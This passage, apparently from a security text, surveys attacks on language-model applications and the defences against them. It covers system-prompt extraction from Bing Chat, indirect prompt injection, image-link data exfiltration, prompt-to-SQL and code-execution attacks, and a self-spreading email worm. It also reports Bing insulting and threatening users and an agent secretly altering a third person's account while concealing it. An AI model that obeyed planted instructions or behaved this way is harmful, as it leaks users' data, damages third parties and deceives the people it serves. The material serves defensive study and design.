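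Other users received hostile replies. One asked where the new *Avatar* film was showing, and Bing replied that it had not come out yet because the year was still 2022. As the user persisted, the replies became insulting, and one read, "You have not been a good user." Bing also displayed buttons suggesting the user's next message, including "I admit that I was wrong". The text on Google's Smart Reply buttons had come from an approved list, but the model generated the text on Bing's, so the suggestions reflected the same error as the replies.

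GeekWire reported that a conversation with Bing unsettled the *New York Times* columnist Kevin Roose so much that he couldn't sleep afterwards. When a student named Marvin von Hagen asked Bing for its honest opinion of him, the reply described him as a potential threat and included the line "I will not harm you unless you harm me first".

Von Hagen had earlier obtained Bing's confidential instructions by posing as a developer at OpenAI. Other people extracted effectively the same document by different methods, which is why Willison thought it was genuine. The model revealed its codename, Sydney, to many people even though the document instructed it not to. According to the document, the chat window also did not support images. A limit like that does not depend on the model following instructions, because the software can't display an image whatever the model writes. Later assistants did display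 images, and attackers used them to leak private data.

### Why Microsoft limited the length of conversations

After the first week, Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge* acknowledged that sessions of 15 or more questions could make Bing repetitive or provoke replies outside "our designed tone". Microsoft explained that a long session could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and that the model sometimes adopted the tone of the user's messages.

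Both make sense given that each new prompt contains the earlier conversation. The likely continuation of an argument is more argument.

On February 17 Microsoft limited users to 5 turns (one question and one reply each) per session and 50 per day. After the fifth turn, Bing prompted the user to start a new topic and cleared the context, so the earlier conversation was no longer in the prompt. Microsoft reported that the vast majority of people found their answers within five turns and that only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages.

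The cap changed what the model received and how much it could write in one conversation. Microsoft could impose the cap so quickly because it required no change to the model.

| Date in 2023 | Turns per session | Turns per day |
|---|---|---|
| February 17 | 5 | 50 |
| The following week | 6 | 60 |
| March 8 | 10 | 120 |
| Later in March | 15 | 150 |
| By March 31 | 20 | 200 |
| June 1 | 30 | 300 |

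Microsoft started raising the limits because users had asked for longer chats. It also admitted that its internal testing would not typically have found such long conversations. Digital Trends (2023), Windows Central's *Bing Chat now supports 15 chats per session and 150 per day* and Tech Newsday's *Microsoft increases Bing Chat's session limit* (2023) reported the March increases. *Bing Chat increases turn limit to 30* (Okemwa, 2023) reports that even 30 turns were too few for some technical users who wanted to produce long documents.

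The published conversations suggest what the cap could prevent. In the argument about *Avatar*, Bing did not accuse the user of wasting its time until at least the user's eighth message. A limit of five turns would have ended the session while Bing was only wrong about the date. But Bing's promise not to harm von Hagen came in a reply that began with its standard greeting, which it was instructed to use only at the start of a conversation. No cap on length would have prevented that, and the made-up financial figures did not need a long conversation either.

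The cap's overall effect is harder to judge because Microsoft was improving the model at the same time. Those improvements may explain the later increase to 30 turns better than anything Microsoft learned from the cap.

### Instructions in the pages a model reads

Bing Chat's ability to read web pages also exposed its users to attacks from people who never used the chatbot. In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake and colleagues (2023) observed that previous work had assumed the user typed the attack. They argued that applications built on language models "blur the line between data and instructions". Someone who controls a web page can therefore attack a user whose assistant reads it.

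The researchers tested this attack on Bing Chat and on assistants they had built with GPT-4. In the sidebar of Microsoft's Edge browser, Bing Chat could read the page the user had open, so the researchers hid instructions in pages stored on their own computer and opened them in Edge. This let them attack the real product without putting live injections on the public web.

Several of the attacks required only that the product display the model's answer. Hidden instructions could make the assistant summarise a document falsely, deny that Albert Einstein had won a Nobel Prize, or leave out information from a particular newspaper. Another injection told Bing Chat to find out the user's real name without telling it what to say, and the model worked the question into the conversation.

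When a user answers the model's request for their name, the name goes to Microsoft, and the attacker still has to get it from there. In the demonstration, the injected instructions made the model offer a link with the name in the web address, so that clicking it would send the name to the attacker. Displaying links as plain, unclickable text would have made this much harder, but it would not have prevented the false summaries.

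Web pages have always been able to mislead readers, but a reader can judge a dubious page by its appearance and author. A summary is presented as the search engine's own words, and the instruction that distorted it is invisible to the reader. An injection on one page can also change the assistant's answers about other pages in the same conversation. Attackers have since tried the same technique on email summaries.

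Greshake and colleagues showed that these attacks were possible but did not measure how often they succeeded. Their demonstration was reason enough to take the attacks seriously in a product that reads arbitrary pages for millions of people, but designers could not use it to estimate how large the risk was.

### Screenshot attacks

Companies soon put similar chatbots on their own websites, where customers could try the screenshot attacks that Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe. In these attacks, a user gets the chatbot to give an embarrassing reply and shares a screenshot of it, which doesn't require the chatbot to have access to data or tools.

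In December 2023 a visitor to the website of a Chevrolet dealer in Watsonville, California, told the site's chatbot to agree with everything the customer said and to call every reply a legally binding offer. He then offered one dollar for a Chevrolet Tahoe, a large SUV, and the chatbot accepted. The following month a customer of the delivery company DPD, who could not get help with a missing parcel, got its chatbot to swear and write a poem about how useless the company was. DPD blamed a system update and switched off that part of the service.

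The car dealer and DPD both let their chatbots write free text for tasks that hardly required it. A dealer's chatbot could take prices from the stock database and display them in a fixed format, with the model choosing only which car to show. DPD's customer wanted to know where a parcel was, which a chatbot could answer by looking up a record.

### Does provoked text harm anyone?

One could reasonably object that nobody was hurt. The people who asked for the offensive text were the first to read it, and they enjoyed it. A court would probably not enforce the sale of a car for a dollar when the buyer had dictated the seller's acceptance. Developers had made a similar point about fictional characters when they complained about OpenAI's chatbot rules.

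The objection holds for a private conversation about nonsense, but it is weaker when the text concerns someone else. If a user makes a company's bot publicly accuse a named person of a crime, that person did nothing to provoke it. The remoteli.io bot could have posted such an accusation as easily as it posted a threat.

A product can also give the same kind of answer to someone who asks in good faith. Air Canada's website chatbot told a passenger whose grandmother had died that he could apply for a bereavement discount after buying his ticket, which was contrary to the airline's policy. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for the chatbot's advice. In February 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia disagreed and ordered the airline to pay the passenger about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees. The decision does not establish that the chatbot used a language model, and a small-claims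 ruling does not bind other courts, but the tribunal's reasoning applies to any text that a company displays to customers as its own.

Mistakes do more harm when the subject is health, money or law. In 2023 the National Eating Disorders Association, an American charity, withdrew its chatbot Tessa after users reported that it had given them dieting advice. Tessa gave this advice without anyone having to trick it. Ordinary advice about cutting calories can be dangerous for someone with an eating disorder.

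A screenshot of a provoked reply is therefore weak evidence about what honest customers will see, although it proves that the company's instructions can fail. Some designs remove the customer's message from the prompt before the model writes its answer, which makes it much harder for the customer to dictate the wording. These designs would not have helped Air Canada's passenger, who had only asked a question.

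## Output read by browsers, databases, shells and other models, 2023–2024

Greshake and colleagues got Bing Chat to display a link that sent data to the attacker only if the user clicked it. In April 2023, Roman Samoilenko found that ChatGPT could leak a conversation by displaying an image, without the user clicking anything, as Willison recorded in *45 posts tagged “exfiltration-attacks”*.

Models usually write chat replies in Markdown, which uses punctuation marks to indicate headings, bold type, links and images. Rendering software converts the Markdown into part of a web page, and the browser follows the page's instructions. An image in Markdown is written as a description and a web address, so the browser has to request the picture from that address.

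### How an image leaks data

The attack has five steps.

1. The attacker plants instructions in a web page, email or document that the assistant will read.
2. The assistant's software puts this text into the same prompt as something private, such as the user's files or the earlier conversation.
3. The model follows the instructions and writes an image address on the attacker's server. It adds the private data to the end of the address, where websites often put search terms.
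4. The chat window renders the reply, and the browser requests the image.
5. The attacker's server records the requested address, including the data.

The server doesn't have to return a real picture. Samoilenko used a one-pixel image, which left the user almost nothing to notice. The model needs no tools, because the user's browser makes the request.

Samoilenko also planted the instructions in an unusual way. A website added them to any text a visitor copied, so that the visitor would paste them into ChatGPT.

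A web address can hold enough data to be useful to an attacker. Kai Greshake and the security company PromptArmor attacked Writer, a writing assistant for businesses, by hiding instructions in white text on a white web page. They used the instructions to extract 50 characters from the middle of the user's private files. Fifty printable characters can carry up to about 328 bits (50 × log₂ 95), over sixteen times as much as a six-digit login code. In an attack on Google AI Studio, the user uploaded a folder of employee reviews, one of which contained instructions. The model wrote an image address for each file that included a 60-word summary of it, so instructions in one employee's review could expose everyone else's reviews.

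### The first fixes

In *Trust No AI*, the security researcher Johann Rehberger (2024) lists eleven products in which he found and reported the flaw: Bing Chat, ChatGPT, Claude, Discord, GitHub Copilot Chat, Microsoft's Azure AI and five Google products (Bard, Vertex AI, NotebookLM, AI Studio and Colab). The companies chose different fixes, several of which had gaps.

In December 2023 OpenAI made ChatGPT check whether each image address was safe before displaying the image. Willison called this "half-baked", partly because an attacker might get data past the check by hiding it in a file name or a subdomain. More immediately, the check ran on the website but not in the mobile apps, and the Mac app released in 2024 lacked it too. Rehberger combined this gap with ChatGPT's new memory feature, which saves notes for use in later conversations. A planted instruction, once saved as a memory, made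 ChatGPT leak everything the user discussed from then on. The developer has to fix every app that displays the model's output.

Google and Writer relied on a content security policy, which is a list of the domains from which a page may load images or scripts. The website sends this list to the browser, which enforces it whatever the model writes. Bard's policy allowed images only from Google's own domains, but one of those domains let anyone run small programs, and the attackers used one to collect the data. Writer's policy allowed a content delivery network on which anyone could rent space. In both cases, one domain open to outsiders was enough to defeat the policy. Writer first replied that the finding was not a security issue, but the leak appeared to be fixed by December 18, 2023, less than three weeks after the report.

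An image proxy is a server that fetches images for the user. It hides the user's IP address from the attacker, but if it requests the full image URL, any private data in that URL still reaches the attacker. To prevent this, the proxy has to reject URLs that the model could have altered.

The surest fix is to display no images or links from the model. In January 2024, Amazon stopped its business assistant, Q, from displaying links. This closes the channel in Amazon's own window, but users lose links to sources they may want to check. GitHub kept images in Copilot Chat but blocked those from untrusted domains.

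Data can still leak after a product stops displaying images. Slack, Discord and Teams automatically fetch a preview of any posted link, so a bot that posts in one of them can leak data without displaying an image. An ordinary link can also leak data if the user clicks it. In February 2024 Rehberger found that a planted email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot search the user's inbox and put what it found into a link, encoded in invisible characters. Microsoft fixed this in July, but Copilot leaked data again in 2025 through a flaw named EchoLeak.

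### Scripts in web pages and control codes in terminals

A web page can also contain scripts, small programs that run in the visitor's browser and can often act with the visitor's login. If a chat product inserts a reply into its page unchanged, any script in the reply may run. Web developers call this cross-site scripting. PortSwigger's *Web LLM attacks* describes a case in which a user asks a model to describe a web page, and a prompt hidden in the page makes the model reply with a script that attacks the user. Rehberger found a cross-site scripting flaw in the chatbot DeepSeek that let an attacker take over a user's account.

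*Escaping*, a remedy older than language models, replaces characters that have a special meaning in some format with codes for displaying the same characters. In HTML, the language of web pages, angle brackets mark the start of a script. If the software escapes them, the browser shows the script as text instead of running it. Escaping works equally well against new scripts because the software doesn't have to detect an attack.

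Escaping a whole reply would also remove its headings and links, so chat products convert the Markdown they permit and escape the rest. If they permit images, escaping does not stop data from leaking through image URLs, because the products render those images by design.

These mistakes persisted even though web developers had known about them for decades. In *New, old and new-old web vulnerabilities in the Era of LLMs*, the security firm Securing reviewed bug reports on open-source language model applications and found that classic flaws such as cross-site scripting still occurred, sometimes in unexpected places.

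Terminals, the text windows in which programmers type commands, display only text, but they treat some invisible sequences of characters as control codes. These codes can change what is on the screen or, in some terminals, copy text to the clipboard. Rehberger describes how a prompt injection can make a model produce such codes and leak data through them. The fix is again a form of escaping, in which the tool prints the codes as visible characters.

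### Questions that become database queries

A database assistant is designed to run what the model writes, whereas a developer who sends output to a browser usually wants only to display it as text. LangChain, a popular framework for building language model applications, includes a component that answers questions from a database. The component sends the model the user's question and a description of the tables. The model writes an SQL query and stops where the results belong, because otherwise it would invent them. LangChain then runs the query, adds the real results to the prompt and has the model write an answer.

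An attacker no longer needs to know SQL to misuse such a system. *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation* (2026) describes this as one case of a general pattern in which the model turns a plain-language request into an attack on a system the attacker cannot reach directly.

In *Prompt-to-SQL Injections in LLM-Integrated Web Applications* (2025), Pedro, Coimbra and colleagues tested the pattern on a job website they had built, which had a GPT-3.5 chatbot. The chatbot's database connection could read and change everything, so the model was the only safeguard. They ran each attack 20 times on two LangChain designs: a "chain", which makes one query per question, and an "agent", which can make several.

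| Attack | Instructions in the prompt | Chain | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete a table | No restrictions | 100% | 100% |
| Change a user's record | No restrictions | 100% | 100% |
| Copy out the table of users | No restrictions | 100% | 100% |
| Delete a table | Never change data | 100% | 100% |
| Read another user's data | Show users only their own data | 100% | 100% |
| Falsify an answer through a planted job advert | Restricted | 100% | 60% |
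| Change a user's email address through a planted job advert | Restricted | Not possible | 100% |

The restrictions written in the prompt stopped the crudest attempts. When the prompt forbade changes, the model refused a plain request to ignore its instructions and delete a table, but it complied when the request included a made-up record of the model having already done so. A user could read another user's data just by claiming to be that person.

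The last attack in the table is the most worrying because the attacker never used the chatbot. When a user asked about job adverts, the agent read one the attacker had planted, changed a third person's email address to the attacker's, and answered the user's question without mentioning the change. The attacker could then request a password reset and take over that person's account.

Pedro and colleagues tested seven models, five of which were reliable enough for both designs. All the attacks on restricted prompts worked against those five, although two of the models carried out the email attack imperfectly, mentioning it in the answer or repeating the change endlessly. GPT-4 was the hardest to manipulate. The models date from 2023, and current ones resist familiar injections much better, so the percentages are better evidence about the design than about how a similar chatbot would behave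 today.

The researchers also hired two security analysts to attack five open-source applications, installed on the researchers' own machines. Each analyst had at most three hours per application. The analysts succeeded in 22 of the 23 applicable combinations of application, model and attack. A small model that the researchers had trained to write attacks succeeded in 11.

Limits that did not depend on the model protected two applications from some of the attacks. Dataherald's code refused to run any query that changed data. Na2SQL ran exactly one query per question, which ruled out the email attack.

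### Defences for a database assistant

Pedro and colleagues built four defences into LangChain. The first checks each query and allows only those that read data. The second rewrites queries so that they can reach only the current user's records. If the model asks for everyone's email address, the software changes

SELECT email FROM users

into

SELECT email FROM (SELECT * FROM users WHERE user_id = 5) AS users_alias

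where 5 is the number of the user who is logged in. However cleverly the attacker persuades the model, the outer query sees only one person's data. Checking took 0.7 milliseconds on average and rewriting 1.87.

The third defence loads the user's own data into the prompt beforehand so that the model has less need to query the database, which is practical only for small amounts of data. Pedro, Carreira and colleagues (2023), in *From Prompt Injections to SQL Injection Attacks*, an earlier version of the study, also proposed giving the chatbot a read-only database account. This is simple and very fast, but the permissions apply to whole tables, so a chatbot that can read one user's record can read every record in that table.

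None of these measures stopped the planted job advert from falsifying an answer, because the query was legitimate, the user was entitled to the results, and the attack took effect only when the model read them. Only the fourth defence, a second model that inspects the results for planted instructions, worked against this attack. It detected 99.55% of 1,120 malicious prompts, raised no false alarms on 150 harmless results, and added roughly 0.4 seconds per check.

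These figures are good, but the prompts weren't written to evade this detector. The analysts wrote some of them to attack the unprotected applications, and a model generated the rest. An attacker who knew about the detector could keep trying until something worked, whereas a correctly written read-only rule blocks every data-changing query, whatever the wording.

It is also unclear how often attackers do this. Pedro, Coimbra and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *Words Become SQL* that public reports of attackers deleting customer databases this way are rare. They point instead to documented vulnerabilities in widely used frameworks, including cases where attackers got around tools that were supposed to be read-only.

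### Running code that a model wrote

Language models in 2023 were unreliable at arithmetic but could often write a correct program to do it, so developers built applications that ran the model's programs. *Generative AI Models* (2024) describes a website that solves maths problems. A visitor types a problem in words, the model writes code to solve it, and the site runs the code and displays the result. A visitor who types something other than a maths problem may get the site to run code that copies or encrypts its database. Security researchers call this *remote code execution*, which means that an attacker runs programs of their choice on someone else's computer.

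In *Demystifying RCE Vulnerabilities in LLM-Integrated Apps*, Liu, Deng and colleagues (2023) looked for this flaw, first in 11 frameworks, with a tool they called LLMSmith. The tool located the functions that execute code and traced backwards to find paths to them from the functions offered to developers. It found 51 paths, from which the researchers identified 20 vulnerabilities. Nineteen allowed remote code execution, and the other allowed an attacker to read and write files. The frameworks' developers confirmed 17.

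The researchers then tested 51 deployed applications that seemed likely to be vulnerable. A model's output may include a plausible but false result for a program that never ran, so they asked for things a model could hardly produce without running code, such as the cryptographic hash of a random string. If the answers were right, they tried a harmless system command, then a connection to the internet, and finally a program that gave them lasting control of the server.

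Researchers successfully attacked 17 of the 51 applications, 16 through remote code execution and one through SQL injection. They could take control of the server in 14 cases and get full administrator rights in four of those. Seven of the 16 code execution attacks needed no special technique. The others required prompting the model to ignore its restrictions or getting around limits on what the code could do.

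| Why the other 34 attacks failed | Applications |
|---|---|
| The application was broken | 13 |
| It could not run code | 10 |
| It restricted what users could type | 3 |
| It protected the place where code ran | 2 |
| Unknown | 6 |

So only two applications had protected the environment where the code ran. The attacks succeeded on 17 of the 28 applications left after excluding 23 that were broken or could not run code. This rate is not an estimate for language model applications in general, because Liu and colleagues chose ones likely to have the flaw.

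They also report that attacks succeeded on 58.3% of the applications whose source code was public and on only 11.1% of the others, and they attribute the gap to attackers being able to read the code. Access to the code probably explains less of the gap than it seems to, because they selected the public applications for containing a vulnerable function but found the others by searching for keywords, and nine of the 27 found this way did not run code at all.

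Someone who manipulates an ordinary chatbot conversation is usually the only person who sees the result, but an attacker who takes over the server can also affect other users. In tests on their own copy of an application, Liu and colleagues took control of the server and could then edit its code to give other users false answers and collect the secret keys those users had typed in.

The defence is to run the code somewhere it can do little harm. PandasAI, a framework for analysing data, banned certain words and functions, but the researchers got around the ban with ordinary features of the programming language. Auto-GPT ran each program in a container, a partly isolated environment on the same machine. LLMSmith found no exploitable flaw there, although other researchers had earlier escaped the container by overwriting its settings file. Containers also made the application slower.

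The two protected applications ran the model's code in the user's browser, where it could not access the server. This solves the problem when attackers can only type injections themselves, since they attack only their own computer. If the instructions come from a spreadsheet that somebody else sent, the victim's browser runs the code, and the developer still has to isolate it from the rest of the page. Fewer code libraries also work in the browser, and the first load can be very slow.

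The flaw still occurs. *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities* (2026) gathers 116 vulnerabilities in software built on or around language models. It cites one from 2025 in vLLM, a program for running models, where the weak point was the code that interpreted a model's requests to use tools.

The security company JFrog found a code execution flaw in the database tool Vanna.AI. In *When Prompts Go Rogue*, it calls an injection "integrated" if the model is connected to something that executes commands or makes decisions, and "isolated" if the damage stays within the text. The image channel shows that a developer can easily misclassify a chatbot without tools as isolated by overlooking that a browser renders its replies.

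### Replies that carry instructions to other assistants

Browsers, databases and shells execute formal languages, but a language model will act on plain English, so one assistant's reply can attack another assistant that reads it. In *Here Comes The AI Worm*, Cohen, Bitton and Nassi (2024) used this to build a self-spreading email named Morris II, after the Morris worm that spread across the internet in 1988.

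They targeted an email assistant that uses *retrieval-augmented generation*. It stores incoming messages, and when it writes an email, it searches them for relevant ones and adds those to the prompt. An attacker's message can therefore sit unnoticed until the assistant retrieves it for an email to someone else.

The planted passage had three parts: text that gets the model to accept the instructions, an instruction to copy the whole passage into the reply, and a harmful task such as listing private information from other emails. If *G* is the model, *w* the planted passage and *p* the result of the harmful task, the attack works when

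G(text + w + text) → other text + w + p.

Because *w* appears on both sides, the reply can affect the recipient's assistant in the same way the first email affected this one. The recipient's assistant stores the reply, retrieves it later and copies the passage again.

The first version of the work, in March 2024, covered spam and the theft of personal data, according to the abstract Schneier quotes in *LLM Prompt Injection Worm*. Tom's Hardware reported in *AI worm infects users via AI-enabled email clients* that it used Gemini Pro, ChatGPT 4.0 and LLaVA. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the later version was tested on 2,000 messages from 20 employees of Enron, an American energy company whose emails had become public. Cohen and colleagues report that the worm compromised one new assistant for every five emails the model generated.

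They tested only an assistant they had written themselves, to avoid releasing a real worm. They call the attack "zero-click", meaning the recipient needn't open an attachment or click a link. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* points out that the assistant still has to store the message, retrieve it at the right moment and follow its instructions. Each step can fail. The experiment shows that such a worm is possible, not that one has spread through public email.

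### What changes when replies wait as drafts

Cohen and colleagues included the case where the assistant writes a draft and the user sends it. In their sample attack, the draft had a normal reply followed by two copies of the instructions and a numbered list of up to 20 private facts. A user who read to the end would almost certainly notice the additions. But a better attacker would try to hide them, and some users send drafts without reading them.

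Even careless reviewing could slow a worm down, though. Suppose an infected assistant writes *n* emails, that one in five would infect a new assistant if sent, and that users send a share *s* of the infected drafts unchanged. The average number of new infections is then

n × s ÷ 5.

If the assistant sends everything automatically, *s* is 1, and 20 emails lead to four new infections, each of which can lead to four more. If users stop more than three quarters of the infected drafts, each infection leads to fewer than one new infection on average, and the worm dies out. This calculation assumes that every recipient uses a vulnerable assistant, so in practice users would need to stop a smaller share.

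This calculation is more reassuring for the population than for individuals, because even a worm that dies out has leaked the private facts in every draft that someone failed to read.

Cohen and colleagues also built an automatic check, the Virtual Donkey, which compares the model's input with its output. A self-copying passage makes the two unusually similar. The check caught every worm in the tests and wrongly flagged 1.5% of harmless cases. It is a sensible way to stop copying, but an email that steals data without reproducing itself doesn't create this similarity.

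Researchers have since demonstrated similar attacks on assistants that do more than write email. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026) describes AgentHopper, which spread between coding assistants through shared code repositories. *AgentWorm* (2026) reports self-spreading messages among agents in a laboratory copy of OpenClaw, an agent system. It predicts slower spread in real use, because ordinary messages would compete for the model's attention and some platforms would cut or filter the text.

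### OWASP's rule for model output

OWASP gave these failures a common name in 2023, when its first list of risks for language model applications put "insecure output handling" second. The 2025 list renamed the entry "improper output handling" and put it fifth. *LLM05:2025 Improper Output Handling* defines the problem as insufficient checking and cleaning of a model's output before it reaches other components. Its examples include output passed directly into a system shell, web page, database query, file path or email template. It treats people's excessive trust in a model's output as a separate problem.

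Its main rule is to "treat the model as any other user". Whoever controls the prompt can influence the output, so passing the output to a database gives that person indirect access to the database. Developers already know not to trust what visitors type into a form, and under this rule they should treat the model's output the same way. The guidance recommends escaping output according to where it will go, using parameterised queries for databases, and setting a strict content security policy for web pages.

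The rule works best when the receiving program has a fixed grammar and the developer wants to pass it only data. A web page can safely display any escaped reply. Parameterised queries are equally reliable if the developer writes the query and the model supplies only a value, such as a city name.

The advice on parameterised queries doesn't fit an assistant that writes the whole query, because there is no fixed structure into which the software can insert a value. Pedro and colleagues found that traditional tools for cleaning SQL had nothing to flag, since the malicious query was well-formed. They recommend avoiding such designs where possible. Otherwise, the developer has to limit what the query may do, as the rewriting defence does. Escaping a program would stop it from running, so for code the developer has to restrict where it runs.

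"Any other user" also doesn't specify which user. OWASP says the problem is worse when an application gives the model more privileges than its users have. Running the model's queries with the current user's permissions removes those extra privileges, which is enough if the attacker is the person typing. But if the instructions come from a planted document, the attacker can still use the victim's permissions. The safer reading is to trust the output no more than the least trusted author of anything in the prompt. PortSwigger similarly advises giving the model only data that the user with the fewest privileges may see.

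The rule is weakest when the consumer understands plain language. Rehberger got the writing assistant in Google Docs to produce a message urging the user to call a scammer's number. Escaping cannot make such a message safe, because it contains no special characters and the harm comes from the user reading it. Google had not resolved the issue by the end of 2024, a year and a half after he reported it.

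A model that reads another model's output is also vulnerable to instructions in that text, and it may have tools. Escaping brackets and quotation marks doesn't stop it from understanding a request such as "please forward the invoices to this address". Quotation marks had already failed as a defence in 2022. *Shifting from Injection to Interaction* (Singh, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026) matches OWASP's entry to long-established categories of software weakness, including improper escaping, but lists hostile instructions in natural language among the unsolved problems. A developer who connects two models can have a detector inspect the first model's output, limit what the second model can do, or pass on only a number or a choice from a fixed list.

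## Keeping untrusted text away from the model that acts, 2023–2026

An email assistant has to read messages from strangers and act for its user. Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed giving these jobs to two models. The *privileged model* takes the user's request, plans the work and calls tools, but never reads untrusted text. The *quarantined model* reads the untrusted text but cannot call tools. Willison assumed that an attacker could take over the quarantined model at any moment, and designed the rest of the system so that this would do little harm.

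### One request through two models

A model calls a tool by writing a command in an agreed format. Ordinary software detects the command, runs the tool and normally puts the result into the model's next prompt, including any instructions an attacker has planted in the result. In Willison's design, this software, called the controller, stores the result and gives the privileged model only a name for it.

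A request to summarise the user's latest email goes through seven steps.

1. The controller passes the request to the privileged model.
2. The privileged model writes a command to fetch the latest email and store it as $VAR1.
3. The controller fetches the email and stores it under that name.
4. The privileged model writes a command for the quarantined model to summarise $VAR1.
5. The controller replaces the name with the text of the email, sends it to the quarantined model and stores the summary as $VAR2.
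6. The privileged model writes a short reply that includes the name $VAR2.
7. The controller replaces $VAR2 with the summary and displays the reply to the user.

If the email contains an instruction to delete the inbox, only the quarantined model reads it, and that model cannot delete anything. The privileged model would write the same commands whatever the email contained.

Willison allowed one exception, for cases where the quarantined model sorts text into a fixed set of categories. The controller can check that the output is exactly one of those categories and then show it to the privileged model. Because the categories are fixed, like the approved set in Smart Reply, an attacker cannot use the output to pass their own words to the privileged model.

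Willison nevertheless called the proposal "pretty bad". It makes an assistant harder to build and less pleasant to use, and a single programming mistake that lets untrusted text reach the privileged model undoes the protection.

### Six patterns for limiting an agent

An agent is a system in which a model calls tools, often many times, to finish a task. In June 2025 Beurer-Kellner and colleagues described six ways to build one, including Willison's. All six follow the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any harmful action.

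An *action selector* uses the model only to match a request to an action that developers have prepared. A shop's assistant might fetch a link to the customer's last order or direct the customer to the page for changing a password. The customer sees the result but the model doesn't, so nothing in the result can influence the model. A manipulative customer can at most trigger a different prepared action. However, developers have to think of every action in advance. In an assistant that organises files, this would waste most of the model's ability to search by meaning.

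A *plan-then-execute* agent fixes its list of tool calls before it reads any outside data. If the user asks it to send today's schedule to their boss, it plans to read the calendar and then write one email to the boss's address. The model reads the calendar before writing the email, so a planted calendar entry can change what the email says, but it cannot add another tool call. Tools that look harmless can still be dangerous in combination. If an agent has planned only to find and move files, an injection might make it find confidential ones and put them on a public network drive. The agent also can't handle tasks where the next step depends on the result of the previous one.

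In *map-reduce*, named after a method of splitting up large computations, the software gives each document to a separate model call without tools, restricts the form of the answer, and combines the answers afterwards. For example, if the software has to send this month's invoices to the accounts department, it would use one call per file to answer only whether that file is an invoice. A malicious file can still cause the software to send that file to accounts, but it can't affect how the software treats other files. Some tasks, such as finding contradictions between two contracts, can't be divided this way.

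In the *dual-model* pattern, the user can read the quarantined model's text, but the privileged model refers to it only by a variable name. An attacker can still control the variable's content, including any address or amount that a tool later uses. The privileged model also can't change its approach in response to something surprising in the text.

*Code-then-execute* extends this by having the privileged model write a complete program, which can contain loops and conditions. For example, the model can write a program that notifies all the user's regular collaborators about a holiday without knowing how many there are. An attacker can still alter the values that pass through the program. The model also has to write code for data it has not seen, so developers must document exactly what each tool returns.

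The five patterns above do little against an injection that the user types or pastes in, although an action selector limits what it can achieve. *Context minimisation* removes the user's message once the model no longer needs it. A car dealer's chatbot could turn a customer's question into a database query, delete the question from the prompt, and then write a reply based on the results. A demand for a huge discount would be gone before the model wrote the reply. Anything the model carries over from the message, such as a medical chatbot's summary of a patient's symptoms, can still contain an injection. Deleting the summary as well would prevent this, but then the reply couldn't respond to anything the patient said.

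### A medicine leaflet and a pile of résumés

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues work through ten applications, including a chatbot that answers questions about medicines from their leaflets. They treat the leaflets as trustworthy because regulators check them closely, so the danger is in what the model might tell the user. Depending on the country, the law may forbid the chatbot to discuss competitors' drugs or to give advice that isn't in the leaflet. Even telling someone to ask a doctor could count as medical advice. It would also be wrong for the chatbot to answer a question about nausea with a plain "no" if the leaflet mentions a slight chance of it.

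In the safest design, the model finds the relevant passages and the software displays only those. Every word the user reads comes from the leaflet, however they phrase the question. But the user gets no direct answer and has to interpret formal medical prose. In a version that is easier to read, a model summarises the passages without seeing the question. This prevents the user from dictating the wording, but the model can again make mistakes.

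Neither version guarantees that the model picks the right passages. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out that a user could get the model to leave out the warnings about who should not take the drug. A user has little reason to do this, but the model could make the same omission by accident, and the reader would see only accurate text. Showing the whole section that a passage comes from would reduce this risk but give the reader more to read.

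A résumé screener serves a trustworthy recruiter but handles untrusted documents. A simple design ranks résumés by their similarity to the job requirements and shows the recruiter the closest matches. No model reads the raw résumés, so hidden instructions have no effect, although a candidate can still rise in the ranking by imitating the job advert. If a model then summarises the top few résumés, instructions hidden in them can take effect.

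In the map-reduce version, a model first chooses the criteria without seeing any résumés. A separate call then reads each résumé and fills in a fixed form, with fields such as years of experience, work in a particular industry and highest degree. If the form allows 0 to 50 years, a yes or no for the industry, and four levels of degree, it can be filled in 51 × 2 × 4 = 408 ways, so each candidate controls less than 9 bits. A candidate can't fit instructions about a rival into that space, but can still falsely claim 50 years' experience.

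Candidates could always lie on a résumé, but a hidden instruction can put false information on the form while the résumé itself looks honest, so the recruiter should compare the two before inviting anyone. The form also leaves out anything it has no field for, such as an unusual career that suits the job.

If recruiters want the ranking explained in words, the privileged model can write a sentence with blanks, such as "Candidate A has ___ more years of experience than Candidate B," and a program can calculate the number from the forms. The number may be false, but candidates cannot control the wording of the sentence.

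### CaMeL's rules about where data may go

In 2025 Debenedetti and colleagues described a flaw in the dual-model design. Willison (2025) admitted in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* that he had not noticed it. Suppose a user asks an assistant to send Bob the document he requested at the last meeting. Bob's address and the document's name are in the meeting notes, so the quarantined model has to extract them. Instructions planted in the notes can make it return the attacker's address instead of Bob's. The privileged model then sends the document to the attacker without having read the instructions.

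Debenedetti and colleagues' system, CaMeL, was published by Google DeepMind. Its privileged model writes a program in a restricted form of the language Python. For Bob's document, the program might look like this:

```
notes = read_meeting_notes()
address = quarantined_model("Find Bob's address", notes)
name = quarantined_model("Find the document he wants", notes)
document = fetch_document(name)
send_email(recipient=address, attachment=document)
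```

A special interpreter runs the program and tags each value. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), the tags record the value's sources and who may read it. The address, for example, is tagged as coming from the notes. Before sending the email, the interpreter checks a policy, which might require a trusted recipient. If the address is unfamiliar, the software can ask the user to approve it. This works even if no person or machine recognises the attack.

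The design also helps privacy. Extracting an address is easier than writing a program, so a small quarantined model on the user's device may be good enough. The company that runs the privileged model then never receives the notes.

Writing the policies and keeping them up to date is the difficult part. Willison, who has worked on application security for two decades, doubts that ordinary users can do this. If the policies are too strict, users get so many approval requests that they stop reading them.

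### FIDES and its labels

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* describes FIDES, in which Microsoft researchers took a similar approach. Its planning model chooses one tool call at a time, as ordinary agents do, instead of writing a whole program in advance. The surrounding software gives every piece of data two labels, one for whether it is trusted and one for who may read it.

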